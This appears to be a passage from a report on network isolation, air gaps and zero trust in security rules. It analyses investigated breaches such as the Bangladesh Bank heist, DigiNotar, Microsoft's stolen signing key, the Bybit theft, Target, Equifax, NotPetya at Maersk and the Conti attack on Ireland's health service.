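Swift began its customer security programme in 2016, after the theft from Bangladesh Bank. Its first set of controls, published the following year, had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. The first mandatory control requires a bank to keep its Swift servers in a secure zone, separated by a firewall from ordinary office computers, and to restrict internet access from inside the zone. Operators whose computers are outside the zone connect through a jump server, an intermediate machine that the bank can lock down and monitor.

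Swift does not require an air gap, since payment systems have to exchange messages with other banks throughout the day. It enforces its requirements largely through disclosure. Each institution declares its compliance every year and has this assessed by someone independent of the team that runs the system, who may be the institution's own internal auditor. Other banks can ask to see the declaration before they accept the institution's payments, and Swift can report non-compliant institutions to their supervisors.

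### When the rules demand an air gap

| Protected system | Separation required | Ordinary use | What preceded the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified US networks | Separate levels, on different systems or one; approved transfers between them | Constant | Long experience of espionage |
| Rooms for compartmented intelligence | Accredited room, now with radio shielding | Daily | Better foreign interception |
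| Nuclear plant controls | Layered defences; the NRC's guide adds one-way flow | Constant, with readings going out | Security orders after September 11 |
| Industrial controls | Zones and conduits; physical isolation at the highest level | Constant | Growing links to office networks |
| Certificate authorities' root keys | Offline or air-gapped | Rare | DigiNotar breach |
| Domain name system's root key | Offline, with several people present | Four times a year | No loss; designers planned it from the start |
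| Swift payment systems | Secure zone behind a firewall | All day | Bangladesh Bank theft |

How often a system is used explains the differences better than how valuable it is. A reactor's controls are at least as dangerous in the wrong hands as a certificate authority's root key, but plant staff need readings from them every minute. Bodies that responded to a loss also set different requirements. The CA/Browser Forum could demand an offline key because certificate authorities could delegate daily work to other keys, but Swift had no comparable way to take payments offline.

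### Zero trust

While these rules were developing, other engineers concluded that organisations relied too much on network boundaries. Google reached this view after intruders entered its corporate network in 2009. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes the replacement and argues that a protected internal network gives an intruder who gets inside relatively easy access to company systems. The boundary also made less sense once staff worked from many places and used applications hosted in other companies' data centres.

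Google's design gives an employee in the office no more access than one in a café. The company keeps an inventory of its laptops and phones, and each managed device carries a certificate that identifies it. When an employee opens an internal application, the request goes to a proxy, a server that stands in front of the application. The proxy checks who the employee is, whether the device is in the inventory and up to date, and whether this person may use this application. It repeats these checks for each application, so getting into one does not automatically give an intruder access to another.

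John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" in 2010. NIST SP 800-207 (2020) is the standard description of the idea. In its model, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, based on the user's identity, the state of the device and any signs of unusual behaviour. A policy administrator then opens or closes the connection, and a policy enforcement point in the path blocks any connection that the engine has not allowed.

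The US Defense Department adopted zero trust in a 2022 strategy, which lists 152 activities and requires 91 of them by the end of September 2027. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, experts told Bernstein (2026) that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state. They were commenting on an intrusion into the Air Force's Cloud One platform. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) had reported the intrusion the week before.

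### Whether zero trust replaces isolation

Some advocates hold that zero trust makes isolation unnecessary. They argue that if every request is verified, the network it comes from is irrelevant, and that a boundary mainly encourages people to neglect security inside it. CISA's 2022 exercise gives this view some support, since a second login check stopped the attacking team where internal boundaries had not. The worm that spread through TSMC's isolated factories is also some evidence for it.

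The other view is that zero trust suits ordinary systems, which many people use from many places, and that the most valuable systems need both zero trust and isolation. NIST's description supports this view, since it lists microsegmentation as one way to build a zero-trust system. NIST also expects most organisations to run zero trust alongside older perimeter defences for a long time. The Defense Department requires its networks to be divided into smaller parts and has kept its classified networks separate. According to Electronic Design, security engineers also install zero-trust tools inside air-gapped networks in secure rooms. Even Google has to use both, because it runs a certificate authority that browsers trust and the Forum's rules require it to keep that authority's root keys offline.

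Theory also gives reason to doubt that the checks are enough on their own. A policy enforcement point does the same job as the reference monitor of 1972 and has to meet the same three conditions, including being small enough to test completely. Commercial products that inspect identities, devices and behaviour across a whole company are unlikely to be that small. NIST acknowledges that an attacker could subvert the policy engine or use stolen credentials. In the earlier calculation, zero trust lowers *b*, the chance that an intruder crosses from the office network to the valuable machines. Removing the connection brings *b* close to zero as long as nobody restores it.

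The better choice for a given system therefore depends on whether the software that checks requests is more likely to fail than the people who maintain the gap. If hundreds of employees need a system every hour, they will probably find ways across a gap, so good checks are safer. For a root key that staff use four times a year, the checks add little protection beyond the safe and the smart cards, and a network connection would only add risk. The NRC's proposal covers a case in between, safeguards information, for which the regulator now thinks well-controlled network access is good enough.

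The available evidence favours combining isolation with zero trust for the most valuable systems. It does not show how much protection each contributes, because organisations that can afford isolation usually buy many other defences too.

### How much the rules prove

Intelligence agencies, nuclear regulators, certificate authorities and banks all require some separation around their most valuable systems. Their agreement is significant because they face different attackers and bear different costs, but it is less independent than it looks because rule-writers borrow from one another. The NRC's guide drew many of its controls from NIST's catalogues. Publicity also influences which rules appear, since a famous theft can lead to a mandatory control within a year or two, while a success that gets no attention leads to no new rules.

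Rules provide much weaker evidence that compliance reduces losses. Testing that would require comparing losses at institutions that comply with losses at similar ones that do not. That comparison is difficult because most compliance records are confidential, and a bank that takes its secure zone seriously probably also trains its staff better.

The public record is a poor guide to how well isolation works at nuclear plants. The NRC reports that no plant has ever filed a notification under its dedicated rule for cyber incidents, but operators have used the older safety and security reporting procedures instead, so the lack of notifications is weak evidence that incidents were rare. The hundreds of deficiencies that inspectors found don't prove that isolation failed, since a deficiency is a departure from the plan and may never have given an attacker a path.

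Compliance can even distract from the risk. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and intelligence communications, argues that treating ICD 705 as a checklist is as likely to underprotect some rooms as to overprotect others. It adds that agencies still distrust one another's accredited rooms, although the directive was meant partly to let agencies share them.

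## Investigated losses of money and signing keys

Security rules show which boundaries institutions are willing to pay for. Investigations of large losses show what happened when a boundary was missing or somebody found a way around it. Payment systems and signing keys are a good place to start because the assets are so small. A key is a number short enough to write on a card, and a payment order is a message of a few lines, so an intruder who reaches either for a few minutes can cause a loss that takes years to repair. (Investigators study failures, so their reports can explain how a boundary broke but not how often such boundaries hold.)

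### Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank kept part of its reserves in a dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders for that account over Swift. The New York Fed could not see who entered an order in Dhaka, so it relied on the Swift credentials attached to the order. The orders passed through a server called SWIFTLIVE, which also saved or printed a copy of each message.

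In a sworn statement that the US Department of Justice published in 2018, an FBI agent described how the thieves reached this server and attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea. The hackers began studying the websites of Bangladeshi banks in October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent emails to 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank in the name of a job applicant, with a link to a supposed résumé, and sent more in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had installed a backdoor, a program that let them return whenever they liked. They disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many detection systems ignore.

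They then waited for most of a year. On 29 January 2016 they moved between several machines on the bank's network, with the backdoored computer as one of their starting points, and tried at least four times to log in to SWIFTLIVE. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account on the system. The FBI believes they were attacking that business at the same time and mixed up their stolen logins. The mistake helped investigators connect the two intrusions.

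A few days later the thieves ordered transfers worth $951 million. Kabir (2023), in *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, counts 35 orders, of which the New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million. A bank stopped the $20 million meant for Sri Lanka after somebody noticed that the thieves had misspelt the word "foundation" in the recipient's name. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines that accomplices had opened under invented names nine months earlier. (Kaium, in *BB reserve heist*, reports 70 orders for $1.94 billion, about twice the usual figures, possibly because the thieves sent the batch twice.)

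The thieves also modified the Swift software to hide their orders, and the printer in the Swift room stopped producing its record of transactions. Kabir describes how the weekend in Bangladesh, the weekend in the United States and a bank holiday in the Philippines then delayed one warning after another, which gave the thieves about four days. Because staff relied on the system the thieves controlled for their record of outgoing payments, the bank also lost its quickest way of noticing the theft.

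Police alleged that the Swift terminals shared a network with 5,000 other computers, and they described how this happened. In October 2015 the bank installed a new system for settling large domestic payments and connected it to Swift. Police told Reuters, whose report Fortune carried, that Swift's own technicians made the connection and did not install a firewall. They allegedly also set up a wireless link to work on the locked room's computers from other offices, and left it running with only a simple password. They connected the computers with an old switch they had found in the bank. Fortune's *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank Heist* (2016) puts the price of such second-hand switches at $10. A managed switch, which can cost several hundred dollars, would have let engineers create a separate network for the Swift room. The police also complained that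 the cheap switches made it difficult to work out what the intruders had done.

Swift's *Statement on recent allegations* (2016), issued the day these claims appeared, called them false and misleading. It said that the cooperative was neither responsible for the problems nor party to the decisions behind them, and that Bangladesh Bank, like any other user, had to secure its own systems, "starting with basic password protection practices". Six days later the head of a panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government said that Swift had made errors that helped the hackers, according to Fortune's *Bangladeshi Probe Panel's Chief Says SWIFT Responsible for Cyber Theft* (2016). Both sides had an interest in who was blamed, and Bangladeshi officials wanted Swift to accept some responsibility for the loss. The police gave no evidence for their account, nor did Swift in its short statement.

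The FBI's evidence shows that the intruders reached the Swift server from another computer on the bank's network, so a path between them existed, whoever created it. The intruders had been in the network for about seven months when technicians connected the new settlement system, and they moved to the Swift server about three months later. This timing is consistent with the claim that the new connection gave them access to the server, but they may also have had access earlier and waited while they prepared to launder the money.

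A separate network for the Swift room would have blocked the logins of 29 January, but it might not have saved the money. Thieves who could wait a year had time to look for an employee who worked on both networks, or for a way to use the USB port that police said the technicians had left active. A daily statement of the bank's New York account, sent to staff by a route outside the Swift room, could not have prevented the first transfers, but it would have exposed them even while the thieves controlled the server. Swift later began offering its customers such a report.

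The Philippine government recovered $15 million from a casino owner and returned it, but $66.4 million is still missing, according to a Bangla report by bdnews24.com (November 2026). The Philippine central bank imposed its largest fine ever on Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), which had received the transfers. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, but authorities in the Philippines would have to carry out the order, according to the news agency UNB.

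Bangladesh Bank is also suing RCBC in New York. An appeal court dismissed three of its claims in February 2024 and allowed the rest of the case to proceed, as Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024) reports. The parties were still arguing about documents in April 2026, when the judge, Masley (2026), in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, agreed to seal several of them, partly because they could help criminals attack RCBC.

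The criminal case in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. In June 2026 police said their investigation was complete and a draft charge sheet named 64 people and institutions. The draft accuses the central bank's governor at the time of negligence, concealment and trying to erase evidence, according to bdnews24.com's *Reserve heist* (2026). Kaium adds that investigators were examining who had approved the link between the settlement system and the Swift server, and why nobody had properly assessed its risks. On 25 November 2026 the police failed for the 100th time to submit their report, and the court gave them until 30 December. Bonik Barta's *Pressure to drop "deshi" accused is applied in various ways* attributes much of the earlier delay to ministers who wanted the names of Bangladeshi suspects removed, though it relies partly on unnamed sources. Until the police file their evidence in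 court, the public will have only allegations about how the bank's network was arranged.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In 2011 an intruder took control of all eight of its certificate servers over the network. The servers stood in a hardened room shielded to stop electromagnetic signals from escaping.

The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. Its chief executive wrote the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), within days of the case becoming public. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues wrote the final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), which came a year later.

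The company had divided its network into 24 internal segments, with buffer zones between most of them and the internet, according to the final report, which the trade magazine CIO quotes. But nobody strictly enforced the zones, and the firewall had many exceptions for traffic between segments. The interim report found strong indications that staff could reach the certificate servers from the management network, which administrators used to look after the company's machines. All the servers also belonged to a single Windows domain, so they shared one system of logins, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. An intruder with one suitable administrator's password could therefore open every server.

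Traces of the intruder go back to at least 17 June 2011. The intruder first compromised public-facing web servers, then worked inward through the office network and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

The signing keys were in hardware security modules, like the one in ICANN's ceremony. The modules prevented the theft of the keys, but the intruder did not have to extract them. An employee activated a key by inserting a smart card, and while the key was active, anyone who controlled the server could request signatures, because the modules could not distinguish the intruder's requests from the company's. DigiNotar could not give Fox-IT records of when staff had used the cards, though one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

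Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. Somebody used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. When a user tried to open Gmail, the attackers sent the connection to their own server, and the certificate made the user's browser accept it as Google's. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* puts the number of affected internet addresses at 298,140, and the SANS Internet Storm Center reports that more than 99 per cent of them were in Iran. The number of victims is uncertain because several people may share an address and one person may use several. The attackers could also have collected the cookies that keep a user logged in, read the user's email and then reset passwords for other services.

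DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for google.com and did not tell the public. At the end of August an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites.

By then nobody could say how many false certificates existed, because the intruder had controlled the servers that kept the logs. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reports that some may remain unidentified. Browser makers could not block certificates they didn't know about, so they stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government did the same, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011. Threatpost also reports that the intruder left a message on one server that matched another from a break-in at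 the certificate authority Comodo in March 2011, and that several traces pointed to someone in Iran.

The shielding protected against a rare and difficult attack, in which a spy picks up a computer's radio emissions from nearby, but the intruder had a much easier route through an ordinary network connection. Removing the path from the management network would have forced the intruder to find another way in. DigiNotar could not have taken its whole business offline, because customers expect certificates promptly. But it could have activated its most important keys only when an employee was present to use them, and sent its logs through a one-way gateway to a machine that an intruder on the certificate servers could not alter. Reliable logs might not have saved the company, but they would have let browser makers judge how much damage they had to contain.

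### Microsoft's stolen key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's cloud email, the company issues a digital token stating who the user is and signs the token with a secret key. The mail servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. A thief with a copy of the key can therefore use any computer to make tokens for other people's mailboxes, without going back to the system that stores the key.

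In May and June 2023 hackers used forged tokens to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, by the US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a panel of officials and private experts. The Board attributed the operation to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to the Chinese government. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had discovered it because the department paid extra for detailed logs and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

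The stolen key should have been useless for this purpose. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced such keys by hand, and the company stopped in 2021 after one replacement caused a large outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the information for checking consumer and business signatures in one place, and the developers of its mail system assumed that a shared software library would check which kind of account a key was valid for. The library did not, so the mail servers accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes.

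How the key left Microsoft is still unknown. In September 2023 the company published an explanation that seemed to show how an isolated network can leak. According to Microsoft, the signing system ran on a restricted network where staff could not use email or browse the web. When the system crashed in April 2021, it saved a copy of part of its memory for engineers to study. A software fault left the key in this crash file, and Microsoft's scans for such secrets missed it. Staff then followed normal procedure and moved the file to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft said that it no longer had logs to prove the theft but considered this the most probable explanation.

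Microsoft had not found any crash file containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public explanation until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. By then Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when the company created it and that an attacker broke the encryption with a quantum computer. It still thought that operating errors had probably let the key out of the isolated system and that the hackers had found it in the debugging environment. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

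The crash file is therefore a plausible but undocumented example of a leak from an isolated network. There is better evidence that Storm-0558 held a working copy of a key that Microsoft had intended to keep on an isolated system, and that the company had no records that could show how this happened. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Board depended on Microsoft for much of its evidence, but the company is unlikely to have volunteered the finding about its uncorrected explanation.

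More network separation would have helped only if it had stopped the key, or a file containing it, from leaving the isolated network. Microsoft has since moved these keys into hardware that can sign tokens but does not release the keys, and it now replaces the keys automatically. Replacing the key on schedule might have been enough by itself, because if the hackers obtained it during or after the crash of April 2021, the mail servers would already have stopped accepting it the month before. Properly separating consumer keys from business keys would also have protected the government mailboxes, even with the isolated network breached and the old key still in use.

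### Coincheck and Bybit

Anyone who can sign transfers from a cryptocurrency account effectively owns it, and no bank can reverse a transfer once the network has recorded it. Exchanges, which hold currency for customers, therefore usually keep most of the money in cold wallets, whose keys are offline. They keep the rest in hot wallets, whose keys are on connected machines, so that they can pay withdrawals at once.

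Coincheck, an exchange in Tokyo, kept all of its customers' NEM, a less common cryptocurrency, in one hot wallet. A single key controlled the wallet, although NEM allowed wallets to require several. The company kept its customers' bitcoin offline, but said that doing the same for NEM was technically difficult and that it lacked the staff. Attackers emailed malware to employees, used the infected computers to reach the server that handled NEM, and copied the key. In the early hours of 26 January 2018 they transferred about 523 million NEM, worth roughly $530 million at the time, and staff did not notice until late that morning.

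Coincheck traced this route with the help of outside security firms. Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered it to improve its controls and inspected its offices, and the Tokyo police later pursued people who had bought the stolen currency. Coincheck repaid about 260,000 customers from its own funds and within three months agreed to sell itself to Monex, a Japanese broker. An offline key would have blocked the attackers' route. They could still have emptied a small hot wallet, but the exchange would have lost only what it kept there for daily withdrawals.

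Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, took the precautions that Coincheck had neglected. It kept its customers' ether in a cold wallet, and a transfer needed signatures from several executives, each of whom had a key on a separate hardware device that did not release it. On 21 February 2025 Bybit still lost about 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion, in the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to that time.

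The wallet was a program on the Ethereum network that paid out when it received enough valid signatures. To prepare a transfer and collect the signatures, Bybit's executives used a website run by a supplier called Safe. The theft proceeded as follows:

1. Early in February the attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe and stole the credentials that gave the developer access to the company's cloud storage.
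2. Two days before the theft they altered the code of the website. The new code did nothing unusual for other customers and acted only when it recognised Bybit's wallet.
3. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a wallet for daily use. The website displayed the correct amount and destination, but sent a different order to the hardware devices.
4. The devices displayed a long code derived from the order and not a readable description of it. The executives approved it.
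5. The order replaced the program that governed the wallet with one written by the attackers, who could then withdraw everything without any more signatures.
6. Within minutes the attackers restored the original code on Safe's website.

Two security firms hired by Bybit, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the altered code to Safe's cloud storage and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. That conclusion suited their client, but Safe confirmed, against its own interest, that the attackers had got in through its developer's machine. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit borrowed enough ether to cover the loss and kept paying withdrawals.

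The attackers never obtained the keys, so storing them even more securely would not have prevented the theft. The executives needed a second way to check what they were signing. They could have used a separate computer, with software from another supplier, to work out what the order would do and which code it should produce. They could then have compared that code with the one on their devices. Bybit could also have divided the ether among several wallets, so that one bad approval would put less of it at risk.

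The method had been used before. In May 2024 the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million in bitcoin. According to the FBI and Japan's National Police Agency, North Korean hackers posing as recruiters had tricked an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied DMM's wallet software. They then used the employee's access to alter a genuine transfer request from a DMM employee. Nine years earlier, North Korea's Lazarus Group had sent a false job application directly to Bangladesh Bank, rather than posing as recruiters to a supplier's staff.

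### Copied keys and misused keys

| Case | What the intruder gained | What the victim's staff relied on | Most useful missing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | Use of the payment server | Printed records from the same system | A separate network, and account statements by another route |
| DigiNotar | Use of keys inside hardware modules | Logs on the compromised servers | No path from the management network; keys inactive when not needed |
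| Microsoft | A copy of a key | The company's own monitoring, which missed the forged tokens | Hardware that does not release keys, and prompt replacement |
| Coincheck | A copy of a key | Monitoring that took hours to reveal the theft | An offline key |
| Bybit | Valid signatures on a false order | A supplier's website | An independent check of the order |

Isolation is most effective against copying. If Coincheck had stored its NEM key offline, the attackers would have needed someone to carry the key out or bring a false order in. The Microsoft case is less clear because nobody knows how the key leaked, but hardware that never releases a key would have ruled out most of the explanations the company considered.

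Misuse is harder to prevent, because even an isolated key has to sign requests from outside to be useful. Bybit's keys were better isolated than DigiNotar's, yet both companies' hardware produced valid signatures for attackers who had taken over the systems that prepared the requests. An isolated key is therefore only as safe as the systems that present requests to the people or hardware signing them. Those systems include suppliers' computers, which the key's owner may never have inspected.

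The fingerprint that Verisign confirms at ICANN's root-key ceremony defends against this. Bybit's devices also displayed a code derived from the order, but the executives had no independently calculated code to compare it with. The comparison protects the key only if the two values come from different systems, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

Such checks take time. ICANN can spend hours on one file because it signs only four times a year, and an exchange could reasonably spend half an hour on a transfer from its cold wallet. A bank that sends thousands of payment orders a day cannot examine each one so slowly. It has to reserve the slow check for unusually large payments or new recipients, and limit how much money can leave without confirmation from somebody outside the payment system.

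## Investigated losses on undivided company networks

Other intruders have broken into a company's general network and gone on to steal customer records or halt operations. A flat network makes this easier, but each victim described here also had other weaknesses, such as unpatched software or alerts that nobody acted on. In some of these cases, an internal boundary would therefore have prevented only part of the loss, and in the most recent case nobody has publicly established that it would have helped.

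### Target

In November 2013 thieves installed malware on the cash registers of Target, a large US retailer. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards, and the names, addresses and other personal information of up to 70 million customers. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and security firms' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some of the attack steps it describes are conjecture.

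The thieves got in through a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, Fazio Mechanical Services, which had a login to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the theft, they emailed malware to Fazio and stole the login. Fazio reportedly used a free anti-malware program that did not scan continuously, and a former Target manager said Target rarely asked small contractors for a second proof of identity. The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November, tried their malware on a few registers, and had installed it on most of Target's registers by the end of the month. The malware copied card details from each register's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted.

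The Senate staff could not establish how the thieves got from a billing system to the registers, but inferred from their success that Target had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems. A former member of Target's security team also thought the contractors' portal was probably not fully separate from the rest of the network.

Stronger evidence appeared in 2015, when the journalist Brian Krebs described a confidential test that Verizon consultants had carried out for Target just after the breach. Once inside the network, the consultants found no controls that kept them from the registers. In one case they reached checkout lanes from a deli scale in a different store. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents Krebs drew on were genuine.

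Target also received a warning in time to act. Its detection software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the thieves installed the program that would export the card data, and again on 2 and 3 December. The thieves began sending the data out on 2 December. Target's staff did not respond to the alerts and had switched off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. They learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

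The ignored alerts probably mattered most, because the first one came two days before any data left. But the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff may have grown used to false alarms. A barrier between the contractors' portal and the registers would have worked even if nobody had read the alerts.

Two months before the theft, an outside assessor certified that the part of Target's network that handled payment cards complied with the card industry's security standard. Such a certificate gives little protection if an intruder can reach that part from the rest of the network.

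### Equifax

Equifax is one of the three large US credit agencies, which keep financial records on most American adults. In March 2017 the US government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites. Equifax forwarded the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the portal where consumers could dispute errors in their records never received it. A scan the following week also missed the flaw in the portal. Attackers found it, and from May they used the portal to steal data.

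The attackers who broke into Equifax obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. It drew on Equifax's own investigation, which attributed the breach to four failures. Equifax had not identified the flaw the attackers used, detected the intrusion, separated its databases from one another, or properly limited access to sensitive information such as passwords.

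The Equifax portal needed only three databases. According to a December 2018 House Oversight Committee staff report, the attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to enter 48 unrelated databases. They sent about 9,000 queries for personal information. eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* argues that proper limits on access would have prevented these queries.

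Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic, but it let encrypted traffic through unchecked because a digital certificate had expired. SecurityWeek, citing the GAO's findings, reports that the certificate expired ten months before the breach, while the House committee said it had been expired for 19 months in total. When staff replaced it on 29 July, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost at once. By then, the attackers had been extracting data for about 76 days.

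A prompt patch would have stopped this intrusion, but the lack of separation had more effect on its size. Equifax said that the attackers had taken dispute documents concerning about 182,000 people, roughly one eight-hundredth of the total. That figure is only a rough guide to what a well-separated portal would have lost, since the portal's own three databases may have held other records. Separation would also have required better protection of passwords, because the attackers had found valid logins.

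Relying on patching alone would be risky against attackers this capable. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and a group with that kind of support could probably have found another flaw.

### Maersk and NotPetya

In 2017, an attack probably aimed at other targets disabled the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Hackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file taxes, and on 27 June they used it to distribute a worm, NotPetya. The US and British governments later attributed the operation to the Russian military. NotPetya resembled ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying.

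No public inquiry has examined how the worm spread through Maersk. The best account is Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*, for which he interviewed current and former employees, most of them anonymously. He reported that Maersk's office in Odessa had M.E.Doc on a single computer, and that this was enough to let the worm in.

NotPetya spread between computers in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March, and it collected passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other computers. The second method also worked on fully updated computers. A single unpatched computer that an administrator had recently used could therefore infect a network of patched ones.

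Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. During that time staff had to handle much of the company's shipping by hand.

Maersk also nearly lost its record of who could log in to which systems. About 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold this record and check logins, backed one another up by constantly exchanging copies. Nobody had planned for all of them to fail together. The worm wiped every controller it could reach, but one in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to England, where Maersk was rebuilding its network, and none of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa. One of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

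Maersk was also slow to replace old software. According to Greenberg, some of its servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2010. But because the worm could use stolen passwords, prompt patching might not have saved the company. Firm divisions between the offices' networks could have confined much of the damage to Ukraine, if an administrator's password for one division had not worked in the others. The lack of these divisions was probably the most important failure, though the evidence comes from journalism and analysis of the worm.

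### Ireland's health service

The clearest official finding about a flat network comes from a review of the cyber attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which commissioned the review and published most of it. The HSE runs the country's public health services and had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. A national network connected these to one another and to hospitals run by independent organisations. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes this network as mostly unsegmented, which gave an attacker "freedom to roam".

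On 18 March 2021 an employee of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) opened an infected spreadsheet that had arrived by email. The computer's antivirus software had not received new definitions for over a year. Criminals then took over administrators' accounts, and on 7 May they first broke into the HSE's servers. Over the next five days they broke into the systems of seven hospitals. At one in the morning on 14 May they released the Conti ransomware, which encrypted about 80 per cent of the HSE's systems, according to its managers' estimate.

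The HSE responded by shutting down its whole network, including systems the ransomware had not affected. Five centres stopped radiotherapy, and 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Laboratory staff carried handwritten results back to the wards. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask about a patient who was due for surgery but had already had the operation.

Part of the harm from a flat network can come from shutting it down. Some hospitals had working computers but lost the national systems they depended on, because the HSE had disconnected everyone. Tested internal boundaries might have let the HSE keep unaffected services running. It restored hospitals in stages, first without the internet, then with a few permitted connections, and finally with normal access.

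The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but the criminals released the decryption key after six days. Recovery still took until late September. PwC thought the HSE would probably have lost a significant amount of data without the key, because it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally.

The HSE failed in many other ways. It had about 15 people in cybersecurity posts, two of them students, and no effective way to monitor the whole network. It also missed several warnings. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin reported malicious activity on 12 May. The next day HSE staff traced the activity to two of their own servers but, The Irish Times reports, decided that it had started at the hospital, so they did not call in outside experts. The company that ran the HSE's antivirus software also emailed a warning that day.

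Two organisations on the same network, Beaumont and the Department of Health, did much better. Both had a "trust" connection with the HSE, which let a user logged in on one network use services on the other without logging in again. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that the attackers entered both organisations through these connections. Monitoring systems at both detected the attackers, and staff prevented widespread encryption. The Department had arranged its monitoring service for €61,000 over three years.

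This comparison suggests that the failure to act on warnings mattered most. The Department and Beaumont were both open to attack through the HSE, but they avoided the worst damage by noticing the attack in time. However, these are only two cases, and both organisations were much smaller than the HSE and so easier to monitor. Beaumont also protected itself partly by blocking access to its systems, which amounts to adding the missing isolation at the last moment.

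One organisation's mistakes affected the whole country because the network was flat. PwC attributed the scale of the damage to the network's design combined with administrators' permissions that nobody had mapped. PwC relied on another firm's forensic work and sampled only nine hospitals, but its conclusion fits the sequence of events. PwC also considered the attack relatively simple. Attackers who had deliberately targeted medical devices, or used a worm like NotPetya, could have done far more harm.

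The HSE had already suffered a smaller ransomware attack in November 2018, when criminals encrypted patients' test results in the laboratory of a hospital in Tullamore. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, investigated the HSE's security measures and its contracts with suppliers there. Its formal decision, *In the matter of Health Service Executive* (2026), is dated 10 June 2026, more than seven years after the attack. Official findings about attacks in 2026 could take as long.

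### Jaguar Land Rover

The British car maker Jaguar Land Rover suffered a far more expensive attack in late August 2025, but the public knows much less about it. The company stopped production for about five weeks, which cut output at its main British plants by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the company said it had shut down its own systems to limit the damage.

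No public inquiry has established that poor separation caused the intrusion to spread, or that the attackers reached the factories' control systems. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that estimates the cost of major cyber incidents, noted that fewer technical details had emerged than usual. It reasoned that the shutdown suggested at least a significant risk that the attackers had reached, or would reach, sensitive plant equipment. It also thought the restart in early October might mean any damage to that equipment was limited. A commentator told SC Media UK that poor segmentation between office and factory networks had forced the company to stop its plants, but this is an outside opinion.

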